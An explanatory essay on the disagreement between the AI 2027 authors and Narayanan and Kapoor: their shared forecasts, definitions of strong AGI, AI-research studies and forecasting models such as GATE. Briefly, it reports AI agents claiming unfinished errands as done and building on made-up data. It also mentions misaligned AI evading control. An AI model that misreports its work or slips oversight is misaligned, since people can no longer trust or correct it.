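In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, joined Narayanan and his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology* in publishing eleven points of agreement in Asterisk. They agreed, for example, that today's AI should not control technology companies, data centers, nuclear weapons or government decisions. All five expect much the same world until about 2029. Most of their disagreement about what happens after that depends on a kind of AI they call *strong AGI*.

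### From a workshop to an essay

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop on the use of AI to do AI research. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society included Thomas Larsen, Sayash Kapoor and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for questions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed. They "were all quite surprised when the effort failed", according to their account in Asterisk. They disagreed wildly about the long run, but their predictions for the next few years mostly matched.

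Carlini continued the discussion at CSET, at a conference called The Curve and elsewhere, and wrote a first draft. The five authors rewrote it several times until each was satisfied that it represented their views. Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* describes the first Curve, which brought together several hundred people from AI companies, Washington think tanks and safety organisations who don't often mix. Steve Newman, who chairs the institute, helped organise the CSET workshop. Narayanan and Kapoor thank the institute in their guide for its work to identify the cruxes of the disagreement.

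CSET's own report on the workshop, by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describes less harmony. Participants with strong views about the future of automated research fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. They easily talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four:

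- *Explosion.* AI speeds up research by perhaps 20 percent at first, then 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. Obstacles don't last, because faster research soon overcomes them.
- *Fizzle.* AI takes over more and more of the research, but the results are too small to drive the next round of improvement, and capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law.* This rule from computer science holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it up. If AI does half the work a hundred times faster and people do the other half at the old speed, the whole goes just under twice as fast.
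- *Expanding pie.* Each time AI takes over some of the work, further progress turns out to need new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

CSET adapted its drawings of the last two from a post in which Kapoor compared his view with *AI 2027*. All four pictures can begin the same way, with researchers getting a modest boost from AI, and diverge later. That explains how participants in the same workshop could disagree so little about the next few years and so much about what follows.

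### The forecasts

Five of the eleven points are forecasts. Three of them make no assumption about strong AGI.

Both sides thought AI might "saturate" most existing benchmarks within a few years, meaning it would match or beat expert humans on every task in these standard tests. They thought this could happen by 2027 or 2028 for every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, possibly with a single AI system that had no special tuning for each test. By April 2026, AI had begun to saturate most major benchmarks, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues.

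But the two sides disagree about how well high benchmark scores predict useful work. SWE-bench asks an AI to fix real bugs in published software. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system could fix them all and still be unable to replace software engineers. The AI 2027 team accepts that there is a gap between scores and useful work but thinks it is smaller. They regard good results on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, as important evidence that AI is close to automating its own development. This is largely a disagreement about the size of the gap, and parts of the gap can be measured. For example, software maintainers can judge whether they would accept bug fixes that pass the SWE-bench tests. Kapoor and colleagues report that maintainers would reject most of them.

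The authors also agree that AI may still be unreliable at simple errands at the end of 2029. None would be very surprised if it could not dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not accidentally book a flight to London. An AI might make an error that bad and then claim to have finished the job. The cause is a long tail of rare situations, any of which can make a system that does well on average fail. The AI 2027 authors think AI companies will plausibly fix this within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

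All five expected early 2029 to look much like 2025, with most people still in work and no AI that discovers new science by itself. AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 already count against that last expectation. The five also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 signatories agreed to this "only barely". Someone who puts the chance at 40 percent and someone who puts it at 1 percent could both sign the statement about AGI and still prepare very differently.

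Both sides also expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor even expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. They compare this to physical work, where machines now do vastly more than all humans combined and people still have plenty to do. AI 2027 predicts that the internet-sized stage will be short, and that AI more important than any earlier technology will soon follow.

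### The policies

The other six points concern policy. Both sides support more transparency from AI companies, independent audits during and after training, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. Like Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" policies, these measures make sense whether the risk of losing control is small or large. Lawmakers can therefore act on them before the dispute ends, but the agreement is little evidence that the two sides' estimates are close.

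They also agree that nobody has solved *alignment*, the problem of training AI to behave as people want, and that tests will often miss alignment failures. They conclude that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier position that people can control AI without first aligning it. The AI 2027 side accepts that position for weaker systems but considers alignment essential for strong AGI, because it expects every other kind of control to fail as AI becomes more superhuman.

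The ban on AI control of critical systems covers current AI. In a note, the AI 2027 camp adds that it may make sense to hand important responsibilities to AI one day, after rigorous proof that it is safe. On this point, they are more open to handing over power than Narayanan, who objects to companies owned by AI whether or not the AI is safe.

Each side also accepts a point one might expect only from the other. The AI 2027 side agrees that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits, helps defenders and teaches people about AI's weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. They still expect other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold back self-improving AI. They want companies to publish capability trends and safety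 incidents quickly, whether or not such rapid improvement ever happens.

### Before and after strong AGI

The authors define strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud": AI that learns, adapts, handles new situations, works on its own and coordinates with other AI at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people can, equally well but faster and more cheaply. Two of their forecasts depend on this definition.

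Both sides agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Before then, they expect that people whose tasks are automated can probably move to other tasks. Automating part of AI research will speed up progress, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts will limit the pace. AI will work mainly as a tool, and industries will hand over tasks as they become convinced that it is reliable.

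*AI 2027* fits this agreement only loosely. In its scenario, algorithmic research is already going ten times faster two months before any AI matches the best human researchers, which most people would call dramatic. A note to the joint essay explains that, in the AI 2027 camp's more exact view, AI stops being normal somewhat before it reaches strong AGI. The agreement is therefore firm for AI like that of 2025 and weaker for AI that can do most of a researcher's job.

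Both sides also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if someone built and deployed it in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in such a world their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Strong AGI would learn new work at least as well as people do, so a person whose task AI took over would no longer have an advantage at the next one.

Together, the two forecasts make it possible to write much of the dispute as a single number. Let q be the chance that strong AGI is built and deployed by 2035. If both forecasts hold, the chance that AI is still a normal technology in 2035 is

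1 − q.

AI 2027 treats strong AGI by 2035 as more likely than not, which puts the chance of a normal 2035 below one half. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure but don't expect strong AGI any time soon, so for them the chance of a normal 2035 is close to one. Someone who puts the chance of strong AGI by 2035 at 25 percent should put the chance of a normal 2035 at 75 percent. This middle position is consistent, despite Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that mixing the two worldviews can lead to contradictions, because it divides probability between two different worlds instead of combining them into one half-transformed world.

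### The dispute by date

The AI 2027 authors gave their medians for strong AGI.

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three moved their dates later over seven months, though the AI Futures Project began to move its forecasts earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland went from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 after corrections to the group's forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, then to 2035 after early results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with another forecaster, then to 2030 because events were running somewhat behind his scenario.

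The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a longer record. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2032 at the end of 2024. He moved it partly because AI progressed unexpectedly fast on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Before that, he had discounted short forecasts because he suspected that people who choose to work on AI safety lean towards them. Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site in 2018 imply a median of around 2070. A date alone therefore doesn't show which worldview someone has. A person can hold one that would fit the normal-technology camp and then move it by decades as evidence comes in, with no sign of having changed his whole way of thinking.

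Narayanan and Kapoor's nearest equivalent is a forecast that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. The AI 2027 team had not been able to get such a definite forecast from them before. But it concerns jobs, not strong AGI, and its meaning depends on whether "people" includes people using AI. If it means people without AI, the forecast implies that strong AGI will not arrive until the mid-2070s at the earliest. If it means people who use AI as a tool, which is how the pair usually define human ability, the forecast could be true even with strong AGI, provided that people still added something to the AI's work.

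With these dates, the forecasts can be set side by side.

| Period | Shared by both sides | AI 2027 authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| To early 2029 | AI beats experts on most benchmarks, may still fail at errands, and leaves most people in work | Strong AGI is a serious possibility | Strong AGI is not close |
| 2029 to 2035 | AI matters at least as much as the internet, now or later | Strong AGI is more likely than not, and far more powerful AI follows quickly | AI adds steady growth and spreads slowly |
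| 2035 to the mid-2070s | No shared forecast | In their more likely futures, AI has already transformed the world | People still do better than AI in many jobs |
| Later, without a date | No shared forecast | AI far beyond people | AI may do most cognitive tasks, and any strong AGI reached gradually lies too far off to plan for |

The two sides differ over a probability in the first row and over what ordinary life will look like in the second. By 2035, anyone should be able to tell which side was closer on the second, but if AI 2027 is right, waiting to find out would be dangerous.

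### Timing and the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor give later dates for strong AGI than AI 2027 does. They also think it "won't be developed in the lab", for instance by making today's language models larger. Building it would take a feedback loop with the real world, like the one that slowly improved self-driving cars, and that loop would limit the speed of progress. AI 2027 treats current developments as signs that strong AGI is on its way.

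A small calculation separates the two parts of this disagreement. Let L be the chance that a company can build strong AGI without many years of real-world feedback. Let a be the chance that it arrives by 2035 if so, and b the chance if the feedback is necessary. Then

q = L·a + (1 − L)·b.

Nobody in the debate has published values for L, a or b, so the values here are invented. Suppose both sides set a at 70 percent and b at 5 percent. Someone who sets L at 90 percent gets a q of about 64 percent, and someone who sets L at 5 percent gets about 8 percent. Their whole difference comes from what they think a laboratory can do. Now suppose a third person also sets L at 90 percent but thinks the work is harder, and lowers a to 30 percent. That person's q is about 28 percent. The differences among Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland look like the difference between the first person and the third, since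 all three expect the laboratory route to work but disagree about how long it takes. Narayanan and Kapoor differ from all three mainly over L.

Part of the timing gap may also come from the two camps answering different questions. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague admit that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of them had assumed nobody would. They now forecast how AI will develop if it advances as fast as is technically feasible. Narayanan and Kapoor count regulation and deliberate caution among the main reasons for slow change. Forecasts that leave these out can differ by years from forecasts that include them, even if both are right.

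Toner and colleagues identify two technical questions that bear on whether L is high or low. One is data efficiency, which Alexander had already argued about with Narayanan and Kapoor. The other is *serial experimentation*. In many fields even the best experts cannot find the answer by reasoning alone. They have to run a trial and use the result to design the next one, so ten thousand copies of an expert may still have to wait for each trial to finish. Simulation gets round this in some areas, such as robotics, and automated laboratories have begun to do so in materials science. Nobody yet knows how widely either method will work.

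An AI company has plenty of data on AI research, because its own staff produce it every day, but much less on farming or medicine. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers, including the tractor maker John Deere and farmers in Iowa, to adapt its models to their work. A company could therefore fully automate AI research and still need years to make the result useful in other fields, which would give governments time to prepare. Some workshop participants found this plausible, while others thought it self-evident that an AI good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Toner and colleagues suggest measuring whether AI needs less data for new tasks as research becomes more automated. If it does, that is evidence for a higher L.

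### Two meanings of "strong AGI"

The two conditional forecasts are evidence that the camps share some common standard for judging their claims. Both sides signed the same sentences after several rounds of rewriting. Narayanan and Kapoor also named in advance an event that would refute their view, which would be hard to do if they could reason only within their own framework. In September 2025 they had written that forecasting the world of 2035 made sense only within the other side's worldview, but two months later they signed forecasts for 2029 and for the next 50 years.

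However, the two sides mean different things by strong AGI. In the joint essay, Narayanan and Kapoor still treat it, like any AGI, as a property of a system and its environment together, whereas Kokotajlo and his colleagues treat it as a property of the system. Their 2026 update defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, regardless of its environment.

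Suppose that in 2031 a company finishes a model that passes every test the company can devise. The company uses it to do AI research, but hospitals, courts and factories don't let it work for another three years. For the AI 2027 team, strong AGI exists in 2031. For Narayanan and Kapoor it doesn't exist yet, because the model hasn't shown that it can do those jobs in real workplaces. Both sides would agree that hospitals in 2032 look normal, but they would disagree about whether the forecast that AI is normal before strong AGI still applies. The AI 2027 team would think the danger had already begun inside the company. Their 2027 scenario is set in almost exactly this kind of period, when a company uses such a model internally but other institutions don't. The other conditional forecast doesn't settle the case either, because it covers strong AGI that someone has built "and deployed", and the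 statement doesn't specify whether a company's use of its own model counts as deployment.

The double meaning also affects the claim about laboratories. If strong AGI by definition includes its surroundings, it cannot exist in a laboratory, and no experiment could show otherwise. Under the "humans in the cloud" definition, the claim can be read as saying that no system trained in a laboratory will pick up unfamiliar jobs as well as top people do, which could turn out to be false. A reader commenting on the essay in Asterisk asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they think it extremely unlikely that AI will handle complicated travel bookings after seeing 10 examples rather than 10,000. A researcher could answer that by giving a new model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job, with the same permissions, and counting how many examples each needs to do it well.

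The word "AGI" obscures a real difference between the two sides. They can state that difference and test most of it, but no test will settle whose permission should count. If hospitals could safely use the model in 2031 but chose to wait until 2034, AI 2027 would treat the wait as a delay in using something that already exists, while Narayanan and Kapoor would treat it as people deciding what AI can do.

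### The metrics they promised

At the end of the joint essay, the five authors promised to work on metrics that would show early which of the two futures is coming. They do not seem to have published a set together, though people close to the project have produced parts of one.

CSET's January 2026 report has close ties to both camps. Larsen co-wrote it, and Kapoor and Carlini contributed to the discussions behind it. It lists indicators to watch, including the length of the tasks AI can complete, how companies divide their research budgets between people and AI, and how long they use their best models internally before releasing them. The indicator that bears directly on the expanding pie is whether, as AI takes over research tasks, human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do. If they do, people will probably keep a place in AI research.

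Toner and colleagues also arrange research skills in levels, from software engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so AI could come close to fully automating research before anyone saw much evidence of it. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how fast AI moves through the lower levels. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, describes 14 metrics for automated AI research from researchers at the University of Oxford and GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

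Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the argument, because each side can explain away results that look bad for it. If AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics see a lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame poor software tools and predict that AI will catch up quickly once the tools improve. If AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see momentum, while sceptics suspect that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. This looks like a difference of worldview, but each explanation implies a prediction, such as whether computer use will improve quickly once better tools arrive. New data can therefore still help bring the sides together, even if it takes longer.

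A second difficulty with the joint forecasts is that the more the camps agree about the next few years, the less anyone can learn from those years about who is right. Suppose one side thought there was a 90 percent chance that AI would saturate the benchmarks by 2028 and the other thought 85 percent. Someone who began with even odds between the two views, and then saw it happen, would move only from 50 percent to about 51 percent in favor of the first. Useful metrics have to measure things the sides already disagree about, such as how soon a benchmark skill turns into dependable work.

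The project nearest to this, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), began in April 2026. It is a Princeton-based group that gives AI long, messy, real tasks and studies in detail what it does. Its 17 founding members include Kapoor and Narayanan, as well as Helen Toner and Steve Newman from the CSET workshop, but no one who wrote *AI 2027*. In its first test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store, making two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and most of the rest to checking the app's status.

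The second CRUX study examined the central question in the dispute, whether AI can do AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, describes the study. The team asked researchers who had written two unpublished papers to write down their research questions, then gave the questions to AI agents with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the agents' ideas impressed them, but the agents quickly dropped those ideas based on poor or made-up data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of one budget unspent. When they found faults in reviewing their own work, they mostly added caveats.

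The team acknowledges that the study covers two papers, that the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and that the reviewers may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The team also has a known position in the debate. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the result afterwards. They also published their disagreements, for instance over whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early choices.

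This result does little to separate the camps, because the AI 2027 authors, whose medians are 2030 and later, also didn't expect AI to do a good researcher's job in 2026. It will be more useful to repeat the test, as the team plans to do, and see how fast the failures disappear. The team would like future studies to include "adversarial collaborators", people who expect the opposite result. Kokotajlo or Lifland could take that role and predict, before the next run, the year by which agents will be writing papers that the original authors would accept.

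## Quantitative models: writing slow diffusion as parameter settings

The AI Futures Project publishes its main forecasting model on a website where anyone can change the settings, and the research group Epoch AI does the same with a model of AI and the world economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a set of estimates, someone should be able to enter those estimates into one of these models and get decades of gradual change. The settings would also have to match their reasons for expecting gradual change, because a model can produce it for reasons they don't accept.

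### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of an AI company's programmers and researchers, and how fast it will improve afterwards. Its inputs are the leading company's computing power and number of researchers each year. The model multiplies computing power by software efficiency to get *effective compute*, its main measure of how capable AI is. A company with three times as many chips, and software that needs half as much computing power for the same result, has six times the effective compute.

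As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the company's coding until it reaches the *automated coder* milestone, when the company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. AI then improves at *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. From then on it improves itself until it approaches the limits of what is possible. Throughout, better AI does more research, which makes software more efficient. This raises effective compute and improves AI further.

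The project originally estimated how much effective compute an automated coder needs from a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured that trend. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and one using *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates. A simple version of the uplift method fits in one line:

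months = D · log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1)).

U is today's uplift, U\* is the uplift an automated coder would give, and D is the number of months the part of the uplift above 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimates are 2 for U, 20 for U\* and 5 months for D, which give about 21 months until an automated coder. The date depends a good deal on today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Kokotajlo's lower bound, from a METR study, is 1.04, which would give 44 months. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4, which would give 13 months. A sceptic could also set D at 20 months, and with Kokotajlo's other numbers the automated coder would be seven years away.

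In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa cuts the full model from 33 settings to 8 and writes research progress as

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β).

Here S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C computing power and f the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the number of people on each of those tasks grows as f rises. It doubles at 50 percent and is a hundred times as large at 99 percent. The exponent α sets how much the extra people speed up research. In the middle of Kwa's ranges it is about 0.2, so putting a hundred times as many people on each remaining task makes research only about two and a half times faster. ζ sets how much extra computing power speeds up research, and β sets how much harder each further improvement becomes.

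Kwa's version reaches 99 percent automation of AI research in 2032. Raising β or the amount of progress needed to automate more tasks delays that date most. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the date to 2034. The date falls after 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. Kwa calls the values "basically educated guesses", but concludes that any reasonable model of this kind will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

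The full model can give much later dates. One setting controls whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete comes more easily than the last, and METR reports that changing it could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found a smaller effect with his own settings. If doublings get no easier, his date moves five years later, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also uses the faster doubling time of recent models. Another setting, the returns to automated research, mainly affects the speed of the takeoff.

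Changes to the model's structure have mattered more than changes to its settings. When the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027, its date for a superhuman coder moved back about five years. About two of those years came from new estimates, including slower growth in computing power and staff. The other three came from changes to the model, which now accounts for research getting harder, assumes a smaller speed-up from early AI tools and includes the computing power that experiments need. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that "disputes about the proper way to model takeoff matter more than evidence" about the settings. Settings and structure don't account for every difference, though. In another post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that much of the gap between his date for the automated coder and Kokotajlo's is a "pure vibes-level difference". The two men share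 a model and a worldview, so people can disagree about structure, or in ways they can't quantify, without differing in worldview.

The AI Futures Model forecasts only what AI can do, so the 2049 date is not the normal-technology forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about hospitals, schools and law firms, which the model leaves out. They could accept its fastest settings and still expect the economy to change slowly. The model needs another variable to express their view.

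### GATE

Models that include the economy go back to one Tom Davidson published in 2023. He divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20 percent of them to automating all of them. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* put the model on a website with the results of 10,000 runs, each with different settings. With Davidson's own settings, the model forecast human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data on computing power and algorithms move the date up to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

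Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) builds on Davidson's approach. Each year an imaginary planner divides the world's output between what people consume and four kinds of investment: ordinary machines and buildings, chips, research on better chips and research on better software. The planner's goal is to maximise people's consumption over time. Chips and research raise effective compute, and effective compute determines the share of work tasks that AI can do:

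f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀).

f₀ is the share that is already automated, C₀ the effective compute at which AI starts to take over more, and C₁ the amount at which it can do everything. Suppose f₀ is 10 percent, C₀ is 10³⁰ calculations and C₁ is 10³⁶. A model trained with 10³³ is halfway on this scale, so AI can do 55 percent of tasks. Moving C₀ and C₁ further apart makes automation more gradual.

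The planner uses the rest of the computing power to run "digital workers", which join human workers on the tasks AI can do. Together they produce a combined amount of work, T. With the default settings, output is

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35,

where K is the stock of machines and buildings and A is all other technology, which stays constant. Some of the output pays for more chips and research, and the loop starts again. GATE measures research in dollars, so AI speeds it up by making the economy richer. Because A is constant, AI in GATE never invents a better drug or battery. Epoch AI acknowledges that this may make its estimates of AI's effect too low.

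Several of GATE's settings can slow growth. One is *adjustment costs*, the extra cost of building quickly. Adding an amount I to the stock of machines and buildings costs

I + a · I² / (2K).

With a at its default of one year, expanding the stock by 10 percent in a year costs 5 percent more than the normal price, and doubling it in a year costs 50 percent more. The extra cost rises more steeply for chips, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build and equipment suppliers can't expand quickly.

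These costs cause delay, but not mainly the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which factories that already have electric motors take decades to reorganise around them. In GATE, once AI can do a task and the planner finds it worthwhile, digital workers start doing it immediately. Neither model has a setting for how long people take to adopt a technology.

| Cause of slowness | AI Futures Model | GATE |
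|---|---|---|
| Scarce work holds back the rest | Between coding tasks, and between labour and computing power | Between all tasks in the economy |
| Building quickly costs more | No; the user enters how fast computing power grows | Yes, for chips, machines and buildings |
| Experiments take time | Partly; experiments need computing power, and since 2026 improved software takes effect only after a new training run | No |
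| People take time to adopt | No | No |

GATE also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, which a sceptic would dispute. Users can make the planner uncertain about how far automation will go, so that it invests more cautiously in case AI stops at, say, 80 percent of tasks. But someone who believes that AI will never do everything can enter that belief only as a mistake the planner will eventually correct.

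### Weak links

A bakery that buys an oven ten times as fast can still sell only as many loaves as its bakers can shape by hand. Economists call a step like shaping a *weak link* because it limits total output however much the other steps improve. If customers were happy to buy unshaped flatbread instead, the new oven would increase sales much more.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily plentiful output from some tasks can make up for scarce output from others. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks, does them x times as productively, and both halves count equally. With output at 1 to start with, it becomes

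Y = (½ · x^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Let x be 10. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82 times its starting level. It can't rise above twice that level, however productive AI becomes. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (1.58 + 0.5)², or 4.33 times its starting level, with no upper limit as AI improves. The same AI doing the same tasks can therefore less than double output or more than quadruple it, depending on σ.

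If the elasticity is below 1, there is always a limit to how far output can rise, and that limit is very sensitive to the exact elasticity. The table shows the limit if half the tasks became unlimited and free.

| Elasticity | Limit on output | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.8 times | The lowest estimate behind GATE's default |
| 0.61 | 2.9 times | GATE's default |
| 0.71 | 5.7 times | Labour and capital in American manufacturing |
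| 0.87 | About 100 times | The highest estimate behind GATE's default, and about the value the AI Futures Model uses for labour and computing power |
| 1 or more | None | |

Epoch AI took its default from earlier measurements for whole economies, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. At 0.45, the scarce half of the work keeps output below double, while at 0.87 it hardly matters in practice, though both values look moderate. On this point, the two camps could hold the same theory, cite the same literature and still expect very different futures.

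The same argument applies to AI research, where the scarce input may be computing power for experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the elasticity of 0.71 that the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated for manufacturing. If AI research had that elasticity, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most about six times faster. But factories are weak evidence about AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula, and labour and computing power could easily replace each other in one but hardly at all in the other. Data on four companies over about a decade are not enough to choose between the two versions.

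The elasticity can also change. Lifland expects that a company with vast amounts of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments, so computing power would limit it less. Workers may also change tasks, and GATE lets users choose between workers who never leave their task and workers who move freely to the tasks AI can't do. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.5, if the workers all moved to the other half of the tasks, labour there would double. Output would rise to 1 / (0.05 + 0.25), or 3.33 times its starting level, instead of 1.82, and the limit would be 4 instead of 2. Epoch AI uses free movement as its default and says this may overstate how fast AI affects the economy.

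The elasticity can matter much less when we know how much code people produce than when we know only how fast the AI is. METR (2026) applied the formula to AI researchers, with code as one input and all their other work as the other. In its *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, researchers produce eight times as much code as before, and their total output rises about 2.8 times whatever the elasticity. When coding can't replace other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must be speeding up each hour of coding by more than eight times. But the extra code is also worth less. When coding can replace other work, the reverse happens, and the two effects nearly cancel. If researchers spend half their time coding at first, an elasticity of 0.5 implies that AI makes coding about 23 times faster per hour, and an elasticity of 2 implies only about 5 times. Total output differs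 by only about 6 percent between the two.

Weak links stop mattering once no task depends on people. If the elasticity is 0.5 and AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do, output can rise to 1 / (1 − f) times its starting level, where f is the automated share of tasks. This is Amdahl's law again. The limit is 20 times at 95 percent automation and 100 times at 99 percent, and there is no limit at 100 percent. The highest share that AI can reach is therefore one of the most important settings in these models. Epoch AI sets it at 100 percent. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that people would always do some important coding tasks better, and lets its coding curve run to 105 percent so that AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. Kwa's curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that for at least 50 years people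 will keep doing jobs that AI does worse, so they could enter a lower ceiling for that period.

### Adding the time people take

Neither of the published models includes adoption, but it takes only one more formula to add it. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users join. If 5 percent of firms have adopted AI at the start, and T is the number of years it takes for adoption to climb from 10 to 90 percent, the share after t years is

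a(t) = 1 / (1 + 19 · 81^(−t/T)).

If firms that have adopted AI produce Y and the others still produce 1, average output is

1 + a(t) · (Y − 1).

After five years, about 14 percent of firms have adopted AI if T is 20 years, and nearly all have if T is 2 years. Combining the two elasticities with the two adoption speeds gives four results.

| Average output after five years | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
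|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption (T = 20) | 1.11 | 1.45 |
| Fast adoption (T = 2) | 1.82 | 4.33 |

The AI is equally capable in all four cases. Slow adoption and a low elasticity together give growth of about 2 percent a year, which few people would notice as a break with the past. Fast adoption and a high elasticity more than quadruple output in five years. Slow adoption only delays the gains. After 20 years with T at 20, 81 percent of firms use AI and output is 1.66 or 3.70 times its starting level, depending on the elasticity.

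The example also shows why you can't distinguish the settings from output alone. An elasticity of 2 with a climb of about 12 years gives the same output after five years, 1.82, as an elasticity of 0.5 with a climb of 2 years. The first setting describes a powerful technology that has reached a quarter of firms, and the second describes a much less useful one that has reached all of them. The first has most of its growth ahead of it, while the second has none. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure adoption separately from output.

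Adoption is hard to measure because the camps count different things. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year, and another that found 76 percent of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. On the curve above, the lawyers' figures imply a T of about 19 months. Narayanan and Kapoor look at the small share of working hours spent using AI, and at how long electrification took to raise productivity. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to check a contract has adopted AI by the first measure, even if her firm works as it did before. The model would need one curve for individual use, which spreads quickly and brings modest gains, and another for the reorganisation of firms, which is slow and brings most of the gains. The camps disagree much more about the second curve.

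They also disagree about whether better AI shortens T. The AI Futures Project expects AI to help with retraining, paperwork and red tape. One could write

T = T₀ / E^θ,

where E is how many times more capable AI has become and θ is how strongly capability speeds up adoption. Suppose T₀ is 20 years and AI becomes ten times as capable. If θ is 1, the climb takes 2 years, and if θ is 0 it still takes 20. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is close to a θ of 0, because they place the limits outside the AI. The two sides could look for evidence in firms that have had access to successive generations of models, and check whether they reorganised faster with each one.

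### What the settings leave out

All this covers only the speed of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about what people can do with AI and what they will choose to do with it, and neither of the two published models has a setting for these claims.

One such claim is that human ability grows along with AI. In GATE, the work done on an automated task is

Tᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ,

the number of human workers plus the number of digital workers. Because the two simply add up, AI can replace a person or work beside one, but it can't make the person any better at the task. A doctor who makes better diagnoses with AI than either of them would alone has no place in this formula. A modeller could fix that by combining Lᵢ and Nᵢ with an elasticity below 1, so that more AI makes each person more valuable. That would need measurements, task by task, of what people still add to the work of the best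 AI, which in chess is almost nothing. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE reduces the way people and AI complement each other to a single constant, when the real pattern is probably richer and changes over time.

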